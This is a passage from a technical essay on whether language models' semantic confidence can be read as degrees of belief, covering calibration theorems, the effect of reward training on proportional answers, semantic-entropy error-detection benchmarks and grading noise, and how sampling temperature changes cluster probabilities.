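Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every string in its top class on those questions would reduce its loss. They describe such changes with a function $\tau$ that assigns a number between $-1$ and 1 to each level of confidence. The perturbed model multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by $e^{\tau}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

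To move from 0.7 to 0.6, $e^{\tau}$ must be about 0.64. After rescaling, every string in the top class has 6/7 of its old probability, and every other string has 4/3. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" keep the same ratio because both are multiplied by 6/7. The loss rises by 0.154 nats on the 60% of questions where the favoured answer is right and falls by 0.288 nats on the other 40%, so on average it falls by about 0.023 nats per question.

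A model is locally loss-optimal for this family of perturbations if none of them lowers its average loss. Theorem 7 in the paper is an equivalence: a model is perfectly $B$-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal on them for this family. The proof looks at how the loss starts to change when someone applies a perturbation very weakly. With $v$ for the semantic confidence, the rate of change is

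$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(v)\,\big(v - \mathbb{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\}\big)\big]$$

If the model is calibrated, the rate of change of the loss is 0 for every $\tau$, because favoured answers with confidence $v$ are right a share $v$ of the time. If the model is overconfident at some level, a $\tau$ that is negative there and 0 elsewhere makes the rate negative, so a weak perturbation lowers the loss. The loss curves upwards along each perturbation, so if a weak version doesn't lower the loss, a strong one doesn't either.

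The theorem extends a result for yes/no predictions that Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. A proper loss, such as the log loss, has its lowest expected value when the stated probability equals the true one. Local optimality is a modest requirement. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated and cannot lower the expected loss by replacing that number with another, though better forecasts exist. Similarly, a language model can be calibrated about capitals without knowing many of them.

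Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect models. For the log loss, it implies that an average mismatch of $c$ between confidence and accuracy leaves at least $2c^2$ nats of avoidable loss per question. This minimum is 0.02 nats for a mismatch of 0.1 and about 0.002 for a mismatch of 0.03, so the loss penalizes small mismatches only weakly.

### From the theorem to real models

Theorem 7 doesn't show that any actual model is locally loss-optimal. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that base models come close to this for any perturbation they can easily learn, since long training should already have made those improvements.

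The assumption can fail for simpler models. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to predict a yes/no label. Numbers with one label are spread evenly from $-3$ to 1, and numbers with the other from $-1$ to 3. The curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated, because no S-shaped curve matches the true probabilities, which are flat at one half across the overlap. A constant prediction of one half would be calibrated, but it has a higher loss.

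Large neural networks can represent many more functions, including simple corrections to their own outputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove calibration for an idealised procedure that minimises loss plus a penalty for complexity, provided the family of models includes the corrected versions and the corrections add little complexity. They treat the claim that ordinary training behaves like this procedure as a heuristic. Low loss on new text matters too, not only on the training text. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly and were often overconfident on new images. Developers of language models use far more data and watch the loss on text outside the training set.

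Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument without grouping answers by meaning. They take all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and compare the model's total probability for them with their share of the training text. If the two differ, scaling the probabilities of those strings up or down would lower the loss. This is a weaker kind of calibration, since it concerns one threshold and ignores meaning, but a base model that has it must still make errors on facts that it could not have learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that never guessed a birthday would no longer match the training text, in which people state birthdays.

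Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a related result about longer stretches of text for recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a memory from token to token. They show that minimising next-token loss produces a network whose output, over any window of $k$ tokens, is nearly indistinguishable from the training text to any checking program below a given size. The proof uses the same idea as Theorem 7: if a program could tell the two apart, reweighting the model's output would lower the loss. But the guarantee assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size of network, and the bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with $k$. To detect the 70/60 error, a program would also have to work out from the question that the model was 70% confident, so whether the theorem rules out that error depends on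 how easy the confidence is to compute.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model produces one token at a time, so it can't reweight whole answers directly. To make a Canberra answer less likely, it has to change the probability of the answer's first token, and then of each later one. To analyze what this requires, Nakkiran and colleagues define the intermediate $B$-confidence $g_i$ as the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class, given the question and the first $i$ tokens of the answer. Before the first token, $g_0$ is the semantic confidence, and $g_i$ then rises or falls as the model adds tokens.

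Theorem 10 gives the rule for perturbing each token. The new probability of token $z_i$ is proportional to the old one times a simple factor:

$$p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x)\,\big[\,1 + (e^{\tau(g_0)} - 1)\,g_i\,\big]$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia begins its answer with "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "The" with probability 0.4 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2. When it begins with "The", it goes on to name Canberra three times in four. Its semantic confidence in Canberra is $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.7$, and the perturbation should reduce this to 0.6.

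| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending on Canberra ($g_1$) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| The | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Applying the rule again to the tokens after "The" lowers Canberra's share there from 0.75 to 0.66. Canberra's total is then $0.34 + 0.39 \times 0.66$, or 0.60.

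The theorem shows that the perturbation is easy to represent if the intermediate confidences are available, because the factor then takes very little computation. This result concerns what a network could compute, and Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that what is easy to represent in this way is also easy to learn. For practical use, they simplify the condition from checking the confidence after every token to asking whether the model could predict its distribution over classes from the question alone, before it writes anything. They count the distribution as predictable if a small trainable addition to the network can learn to output it.

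The prediction is about the model's own answers. A model that names Canberra 70% of the time meets the condition if the addition can learn to output 70%, whether or not Canberra is the right answer. Researchers can therefore test the condition without knowing the correct answers.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality for the perturbations of the top class | Proved (Theorem 7) |
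| Base models are close to optimal for every perturbation that is easy to learn | Assumed, with proofs for idealised cases |
| The perturbations are easy to represent if the intermediate confidences are | Proved (Theorem 10) |
| They are also easy to learn if the model can predict its answer distribution from the question | Conjectured |

### Calibrated to what?

In Theorem 7, an answer is right if it matches the reference text. The theorem also assumes that the loss is minimal on the questions used to test calibration. No developer trains a base model only on trivia questions, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is broad enough to include similar text and that the model can tell different kinds of question apart.

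They expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because people often write false answers to such questions. A model could therefore predict text perfectly and still favour a false answer. Kalai and colleagues likewise note that base models copy errors from their training text.

Even when the favoured answer is true, a share of 0.7 can arise in two ways. In the first, every document gives the correct capital, but the model has learned the fact imperfectly and its loss is lowest if it divides its probability between two cities. The 0.7 then reflects the model's limited information, which is close to what people mean by a credence. In the second, 70% of documents name Canberra and 30% name Sydney, and the model has learned these proportions exactly, so the 0.7 measures disagreement among writers. This model might have enough evidence to work out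 that Canberra is right, but always saying so would raise its loss. If this happened on many questions, a calibration test with true answers could detect it, because the favoured answers would be right more than 70% of the time.

### Proportional answers and best guesses

The theory covers models trained with the log loss because the log loss rewards proportional answers. Suppose that, given everything the model can work out from a question, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. The model gives A a share $q$ and B the remaining $1-q$. Its expected log loss is

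$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The derivative is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is 0 only at $q = 0.7$. The loss curves upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum.

Now suppose that training gives the model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is a straight line that rises with $q$, so the model does best at $q = 1$, where it always answers A.

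| Share given to A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves the general result that a reward-maximising model gives its highest-reward answer with probability 1. RLHF is training on rewards derived from human preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how training leads to this result. In the two-answer example, its equations imply that the logarithm of the odds of A over B grows at a rate proportional to $q(1-q)$. This rate is positive whenever $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so training continues past 0.7. The rate falls as $q$ approaches 1, so a model whose training stops early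 might have a share of 0.9 or 0.95, depending on when it stops.

A cluster probability can equal a credence only if the model answers in proportion to its credences. Someone who always gives their best guess instead answers A every time, whether their credence in A is 0.7 or 0.99. Training with the log loss encourages proportional answers, but rewarding correct answers removes that incentive.

Training computes the log loss from the probabilities at temperature 1, so the calibration argument applies only to those.

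*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) gives the best share for each answer under the usual penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. It is the answer's earlier share times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the shares sum to 1, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the earlier model was calibrated and gave A 0.7, and the expected rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, A's new share is 0.78 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$. Starting from an even split, $\beta = 0.47$ happens to give A the right share, 0.7. But the same penalty gives only 0.84 to an answer that is right with probability 0.9, so it doesn't calibrate the model across questions.

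Reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards, can use other objectives. *On the Algorithmic Bias* also considers one that subtracts the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer from that answer's reward, $r$. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^r$. If the reward were the logarithm of an answer's chance of being right, the model would therefore give each answer in proportion to that chance.

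Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a reward for correctness gives nothing to wrong answers whether they agree or differ, so a model can learn to repeat one mistake. They sample eight answers to each training question and add a reward that favours agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. If a model has ten equally likely dates to choose from, always giving the same one earns 0.1 from the added reward on average, while spreading its answers evenly over all ten earns 0.82. In experiments with three families of instruction-tuned models, their method reduced average calibration error by up to 57%, measured with a confidence score computed from semantic entropy.

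This makes agreement a better sign of correctness, but it doesn't make the shares equal to credences. In the two-answer example, the added reward averages $q$ over the sampled answers if A is right and $1-q$ if B is right. Its expected value is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, the same as for the original reward, and is still highest at $q = 1$.

A best-guess model might still have credences that show up elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues prove that saying "I don't know" is never the best response when a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, and they propose telling the model the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With a credence of 0.7, a model that maximised its expected score would always answer at $t = 0.5$, expecting 0.4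 points, and always abstain at $t = 0.9$, where answering would lose 2 points on average. The threshold at which the model switched would reveal its credence, as a bettor's choices reveal theirs, but the cluster probability would be 1 on either side of that threshold.

### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the theory, which they tested on open-ended questions.

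1. Base models that answer immediately should have calibrated semantic confidence. The wording of the answer should matter little, because the condition concerns its meaning. A short phrase and a full sentence should do about equally well if the model can predict either one's meaning from the question.

2. Reinforcement learning and preference training can break calibration, because they replace the log loss. This is a prediction that the guarantee disappears, and the theory doesn't rule out a calibrated model that developers trained in another way. Fine-tuning by imitation of examples keeps the log loss, so the theory still applies to it. In the abstract of the paper's version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, Nakkiran and colleagues write more broadly that instruction-tuning procedures break calibration, which goes beyond what the theory implies.

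3. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, can break calibration even in a base model. On a hard arithmetic problem, the model generally can't predict its final answer until it has done the working. Working through the problem makes the answer more accurate for the same reason that it removes the basis for calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already observed some of these effects, so agreement with the three predictions is weaker evidence for the mechanism than correctly predicting something unknown would be. The theory also implies, more specifically, that calibration error should be larger where a model's distribution over its own answers is harder to predict from the question.

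## What error-detection scores show

Most experiments on semantic entropy have tested whether the entropy is higher on questions a model gets wrong than on questions it gets right. They have not tested calibration, which is harder. A score that is higher on wrong answers is useful for catching errors, whether or not it has anything to do with belief.

### How a detection test works

For each question in a set with known answers, the model gives one answer for grading and a sample of answers for calculating the entropy. The AUROC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model gets three questions right, with entropies of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 nats, and two wrong, with entropies of 0.7 and 1.2 nats. The 1.2 is higher than all three entropies for right answers, and the 0.7 is higher than two of them.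 The wrong answer therefore has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this test on trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), questions typed into Google (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP), with 400 questions from each. They left out the background passages that come with some of these datasets because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They used six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which gave 30 combinations of model and dataset.

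Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations. An entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691. P(True), in which the model judges whether its main answer is true given its sampled answers, scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for each model family. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

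The same paper also tests longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the researchers checked 150 claims from them by hand and found 45 false. They turned each claim into questions, had GPT-4 answer them, and measured the entropy of the answers. The entropy also separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

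These results were strong for the models of 2023, and they show that variation in meaning tracks errors better than variation in wording does. How far they carry over to other settings depends on the grading method, the models and the tasks.

### Grading the answers

Computing AUROC requires marking every answer right or wrong, and free-form answers seldom match the reference word for word. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each sentence-length answer meant the same as the reference, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. Both methods make mistakes, which affect the AUROC.

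Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the effect of random mistakes. If the grader flips each verdict with probability $p$, whatever the answer, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

With $p = 0.05$, a true AUROC of 0.79 becomes 0.76. This formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common, and the drop grows as the model becomes more accurate than that. If the model gets 10% of the questions wrong, about a third of the answers that the grader marks wrong are right, and the same 0.79 becomes 0.70.

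Random grading mistakes lower the measured performance of every uncertainty score alike, but systematic ones can change which score looks best. For example, a grader that tends to mark long answers wrong favours any score that rises with length. To test how much the choice of grading method matters, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores on several datasets. They first graded answers with an average over several language-model judges, then looked for the grading method under which each score did best. Their table gives the share of datasets on which each score ranked in the top three.

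| Score | Average of several judges | Most flattering grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Answer length, which is not a measure of belief, was better at detecting errors than plain semantic entropy under both kinds of grading. Even among language-model judges, the AUROC varied with the choice of a single judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging over four judges roughly halved this variation.

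*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with eight uncertainty methods, four datasets and four models. Switching among seven ways of grading the answers, with everything else fixed, changed both the methods' AUROC values and their ranking. This problem seems smaller for short answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of answers by hand and found that word overlap and language-model judges were both adequate for grading short answers, but that long answers were much harder to grade. That check used only 50 pairs per dataset, after excluding pairs on which the researcher had no preference.

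Another problem with semantic entropy is that language models often both group the answers and grade them. If the entailment model splits wordy answers into separate clusters and the grader tends to reject wordy answers, entropy will predict the grader's verdicts partly because both models handle wordy answers badly.

### Semantic entropy in the 2026 benchmarks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under one protocol on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, code, mathematics and software tool use. All detectors that need repeated answers used the same five, sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and the researchers excluded refusals. The table shows average AUROCs on eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave to the words of its single graded answer. SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment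 model to check whether the other samples support that answer.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

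Semantic entropy came last on three of the four models. SelfCheckGPT and word overlap used the same five samples, so the samples contained information about correctness that semantic entropy did not capture. Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.76 across all tasks. Some of its lowest scores were on mathematics, where it scored 0.51 and 0.52 for the two Llama models, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 and 0.77.

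Semantic entropy can, however, predict errors well in mathematics. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used it to decide when to send a question from a small model to a larger one. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that *OpenHalDet* also uses. On 250 problems, the semantic entropy of ten answers from Gemma-3 1B predicted that model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. On a second sample of 150 problems, the AUROC was 0.863. The number of answers sampled does not explain the gap between these results and *OpenHalDet*'s, because five answers did as well as ten (0.865 against 0.862).

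The difference may come from what the researchers grouped. Pishehvar and colleagues found that grouping whole responses failed even on a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. A bare "Canberra" does not entail those details, so the responses fell into separate clusters and the entropy was near its maximum. The researchers therefore extracted the short final answer from each response before grouping. In *OpenHalDet* the models write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. If the entailment model compared those full texts, two correct solutions with different steps could count as different meanings. The two studies also used different models and graders, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

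The other 2026 benchmark, *HalluScan*, is much smaller. Cherif tested four instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three datasets, which gave 600 graded responses. Semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.473, so Cherif reversed the score and reported 0.527. Cherif attributes this to small models repeating the same popular misconception when they are wrong and wording their correct answers in more varied ways.

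His breakdown by dataset doesn't fit this explanation well. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the reversal should be strongest there, but the reversed score got only 0.45, so the original direction did slightly better than chance. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the original direction would have scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The clearest reversal was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the models gave only five wrong answers out of 200. Error rates were 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on the Google questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, so the pooled AUROC mostly reflects differences between datasets and is weak evidence of whether entropy picks out the wrong answers within any of them.

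### Perfect ranking without degrees of belief

Even if a future study solved these problems and reported an AUROC of 1, that would not show that the underlying numbers are credences.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence, or dividing it by ten, leaves it unchanged. Models with very different confidences can therefore have the same AUROC. If a model's semantic confidence is 0.9 and 0.8 on two right answers and 0.7 and 0.6 on two wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, because every right answer scores above every wrong one. A second model with confidences of 0.52 and 0.51 on its right answers and 0.50 and 0.49 on its wrong ones also has an AUROC of 1. If these confidences were credences, the first model would be fairly sure of its right answers, while the second would consider its right answers about as likely to be wrong as right.

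Neither model is calibrated. If each of the four answers stands for a hundred like it, the first model is never right when its confidence is 0.7, and the average difference between confidence and success rate is 0.40 for the first model and 0.49 for the second.

A calibrated score can also have a poor AUROC. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.6 on half of its questions and 0.7 on the other half, and its answers are right 60% and 70% of the time. Its confidence behaves as a credence should, but the AUROC is only 0.55, because right and wrong answers often have the same confidence. On a second set of questions, where its confidence is 0.5 half of the time and 0.99 the other half, with matching success rates, its AUROC would be 0.82. A low AUROC is therefore weak evidence against the credence reading, and a difference in AUROC between two datasets may only reflect how much their questions vary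 in difficulty.

*HalluScan* compared six detectors. Reversed semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error (the average gap between the score and the observed error rate), at 0.083, but it ranked answers barely better than chance. A detector that measured agreement between answers ranked them much better, with an AUROC of 0.638, but its calibration error was 0.372. The entropy's good calibration may reflect little self-knowledge in the model. About 56% of the 600 answers were wrong, so a detector that gave every answer a score of 0.56 would have had almost no calibration error, even though its AUROC would have been 0.5, the chance level.

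Semantic entropy is even less like a credence than semantic confidence is, because it leaves out which answer the model favours. A model that names Canberra with probability 0.6, Sydney with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90 nats, and swapping the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney leaves the entropy unchanged. A person whose credences were swapped in this way would bet on Sydney instead of Canberra.

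Entropy and semantic confidence can also rank questions differently by how sure a model is. A model that divides its answers evenly between two cities has a semantic confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.90 for the model that gives Canberra 0.6. The detector would therefore flag the Canberra model first, although its semantic confidence is higher. The entropy that Farquhar and colleagues compute also doesn't measure confidence in the particular answer they grade, which they draw separately at low temperature and which could belong to a minority cluster.

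### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method only at what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, false statements it makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

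Semantic entropy measures variation across random seeds, and confabulations vary with the seed, so high entropy on confabulations is unsurprising. The informative findings are that right answers vary much less, and that arbitrary errors were common enough in 2023 to give an AUROC of 0.79 when the test counted errors of every kind. Semantic entropy also outperformed a classifier trained on hidden states, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error too. Farquhar and colleagues inferred from this that arbitrary errors are a principal category. But the classifier was simple and trained on 400 examples, and in *OpenHalDet* a classifier of the same general type scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on question answering, well above semantic entropy.

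Entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If all ten samples are Sydney, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were Canberra. This limits the AUROC. In their fine-tuning study, Li, Dai and Li found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of one model's wrong answers. If half of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC can be at most 0.91, even if entropy sorts all the remaining answers perfectly. If 30% of the wrong answers were unanimous, the limit would be 0.78.

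In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions whose answers the model knew. They asked each question six times with a plain prompt containing three solved examples, and counted a model as knowing the answer only if all six replies matched the reference. They then put the question in a different prompt. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the new prompt also asked for truthful and accurate responses. With everyday prompts, the three models tested got about 4% to 5% of the known answers wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 11% on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries.

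Simhi and colleagues then measured certainty on these errors in three ways, including semantic entropy. They set the cut-off between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy classed the base version of Mistral-7B as certain in 11% of these errors on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, and the instruction-tuned version as certain in 23% and 31%. Across all models and all three measures, the share of errors made with certainty ranged from 9% to 43%.

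An imperfect detector will leave some errors on the certain side of any cut-off, so these percentages alone might show only that the AUROC is below 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced certain errors under different everyday prompts. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, two prompts' sets of certain errors overlapped by 18% on average, against 6% for random sets of errors of the same size. The certain errors therefore come partly from a stable set of questions.

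A confident error is compatible with the credence reading. People are sometimes certain of falsehoods, and a model that always says Sydney might have a high credence in Sydney. Ten identical answers do not prove certainty, because a model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.95 will produce ten in a row about 60% of the time. The errors in *HACK* are harder to interpret. The model gave the correct answer every time under the plain prompt, then settled on a wrong one under another prompt that asked the same question. If each cluster probability is a credence, the model was nearly sure of two incompatible answers within the same experiment. If the cluster probability describes what the model tends to write under a given prompt, we only need to explain why the second prompt changed that tendency.

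### The information in the spread of answers

An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the spread of a model's answers carries information about whether its answer is right, because a random score could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC leaves open whether this information concerns what the model knows or only how hard the question looks.

Pishehvar and colleagues separated these possibilities by scoring the difficulty of each question alongside the entropy. Their first tests used made-up chains of sums, and the entropy predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830 on the same runs. The rule used only the question's text, yet it predicted errors about as well as the entropy, which required ten samples and an entailment model. This doesn't count against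 credences, since people are also less sure of longer sums, but it removes the reason to think the entropy revealed anything specific to the model.

On GSM8K the entropy passed the same check. Its AUROC was 0.871, against 0.649 for the number of calculation steps in the official solution, a measure of difficulty that isn't available before the problem is solved. The researchers also tested whether the small model's entropy predicted the errors of the larger one, Gemma-3 12B. It scored 0.639, and difficulty alone scored 0.633. So whatever the entropy added to difficulty was specific to the model that produced the answers, as one would expect if the spread of answers reflected that model's grasp of each problem.

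Even accurate error detection does not require a degree of belief. Suppose a model solving mathematics problems sometimes follows a correct method and otherwise makes a mistake at a random step. Each problem has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so the model's answers agree when it mostly follows the correct method and scatter over many numbers when it mostly makes mistakes. Its entropy would then predict its errors very well, although nothing in the model represents how likely it is to be right. The prediction would fail wherever the mistakes all led to the same number, as when a model consistently misreads a word problem. On questions with only two possible answers, wrong answers cannot scatter, so a model that is usually wrong agrees with itself as much as one that is usually right.

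## How sampling settings change the cluster probability

Kuhn and colleagues sampled their answers at temperature 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues sampled theirs at 1. Changing the temperature changes the cluster probabilities even when the model and the question stay the same. Anyone who reads these probabilities as credences therefore has to show either that the effect is small or that one setting is right.

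### Temperature and single-token answers

Dividing every token's score by the temperature $\tau$ has the same effect as raising every token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

$$p_\tau(t) = \frac{p(t)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model names Canberra with probability 0.6, Sydney with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.1, and each answer is a single token. At temperature 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so Canberra's probability rises to 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78. At temperature 2 the formula takes square roots, which brings the three probabilities closer together.

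| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single distribution over tokens, and that the same holds for most other measures of spread. Temperature also never changes how the distribution ranks tokens by probability. They prove that it is the only linear correction to the scores that always keeps the same token most probable.

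### Meanings with several wordings

These guarantees apply to tokens and strings, but not to meanings. Suppose a model writes "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.2 each, and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. Assume that each wording starts with a different token and that the model then completes it with certainty, so that the formula applies to whole strings. At temperature 1, Canberra has a cluster probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives each Canberra wording a weight of 0.04 and Sydney a weight of 0.16. After normalisation, Sydney has a probability of 0.57 and Canberra 0.43.

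| Temperature | Canberra (three wordings) | Sydney (one wording) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The two cities are equally probable at a temperature of about 0.63. Semantic entropy peaks there, although the entropy of the strings rises with temperature throughout. At very high temperatures, the four strings become almost equally likely, so Canberra's share approaches 0.75 because it has three of them. At very low temperatures, the most probable string gets almost all the probability. If the cluster probability were the model's credence, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change which city the model considers more likely to be the capital.

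Lamb and colleagues recommend adjusting temperature to correct semantic confidence, partly because this preserves the ranking of tokens. As the example shows, the adjustment can still reverse the ranking of meanings.

### Tempering one token at a time

Most answers have several tokens, and there are two ways to apply a temperature to them. Whole-answer tempering raises the probability of each complete answer to the power $1/\tau$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1 over all possible answers. This is impractical because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so software applies the temperature separately at each token. The two methods give the same probabilities at temperature 1 but generally different ones at other temperatures.

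Mattei and Loureiro show how different they can be with a toy model that writes two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.51 or B with probability 0.49. After A, the model chooses between two endings with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. After B, it writes one particular ending with probability 0.99. The entropies in the table follow from these numbers.

| Temperature | Entropy, tempering each token (nats) | Entropy, tempering whole answers (nats) |
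|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.02 |

With token-by-token tempering, the entropy falls as the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5 and then rises again. At temperature 1, the most probable complete answer begins with B and continues in the usual way, with a probability of 0.49. At 0.1, the model starts with A 60% of the time, and the ending after A still varies. The probability of the B answer drops to 0.40, whereas tempering whole answers would have raised it to more than 0.99. Close to temperature 0, the software always chooses A and its likelier ending, an answer with a probability of only 0.26 at temperature 1.

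Mattei and Loureiro built this model as a counterexample and leave open how much the effect matters in real language models. Still, anyone who wants to read credences at a temperature other than 1 must also choose between two kinds of tempering, which can give very different shares.

### Excluding unlikely tokens

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the software draws a token. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. In both cases, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

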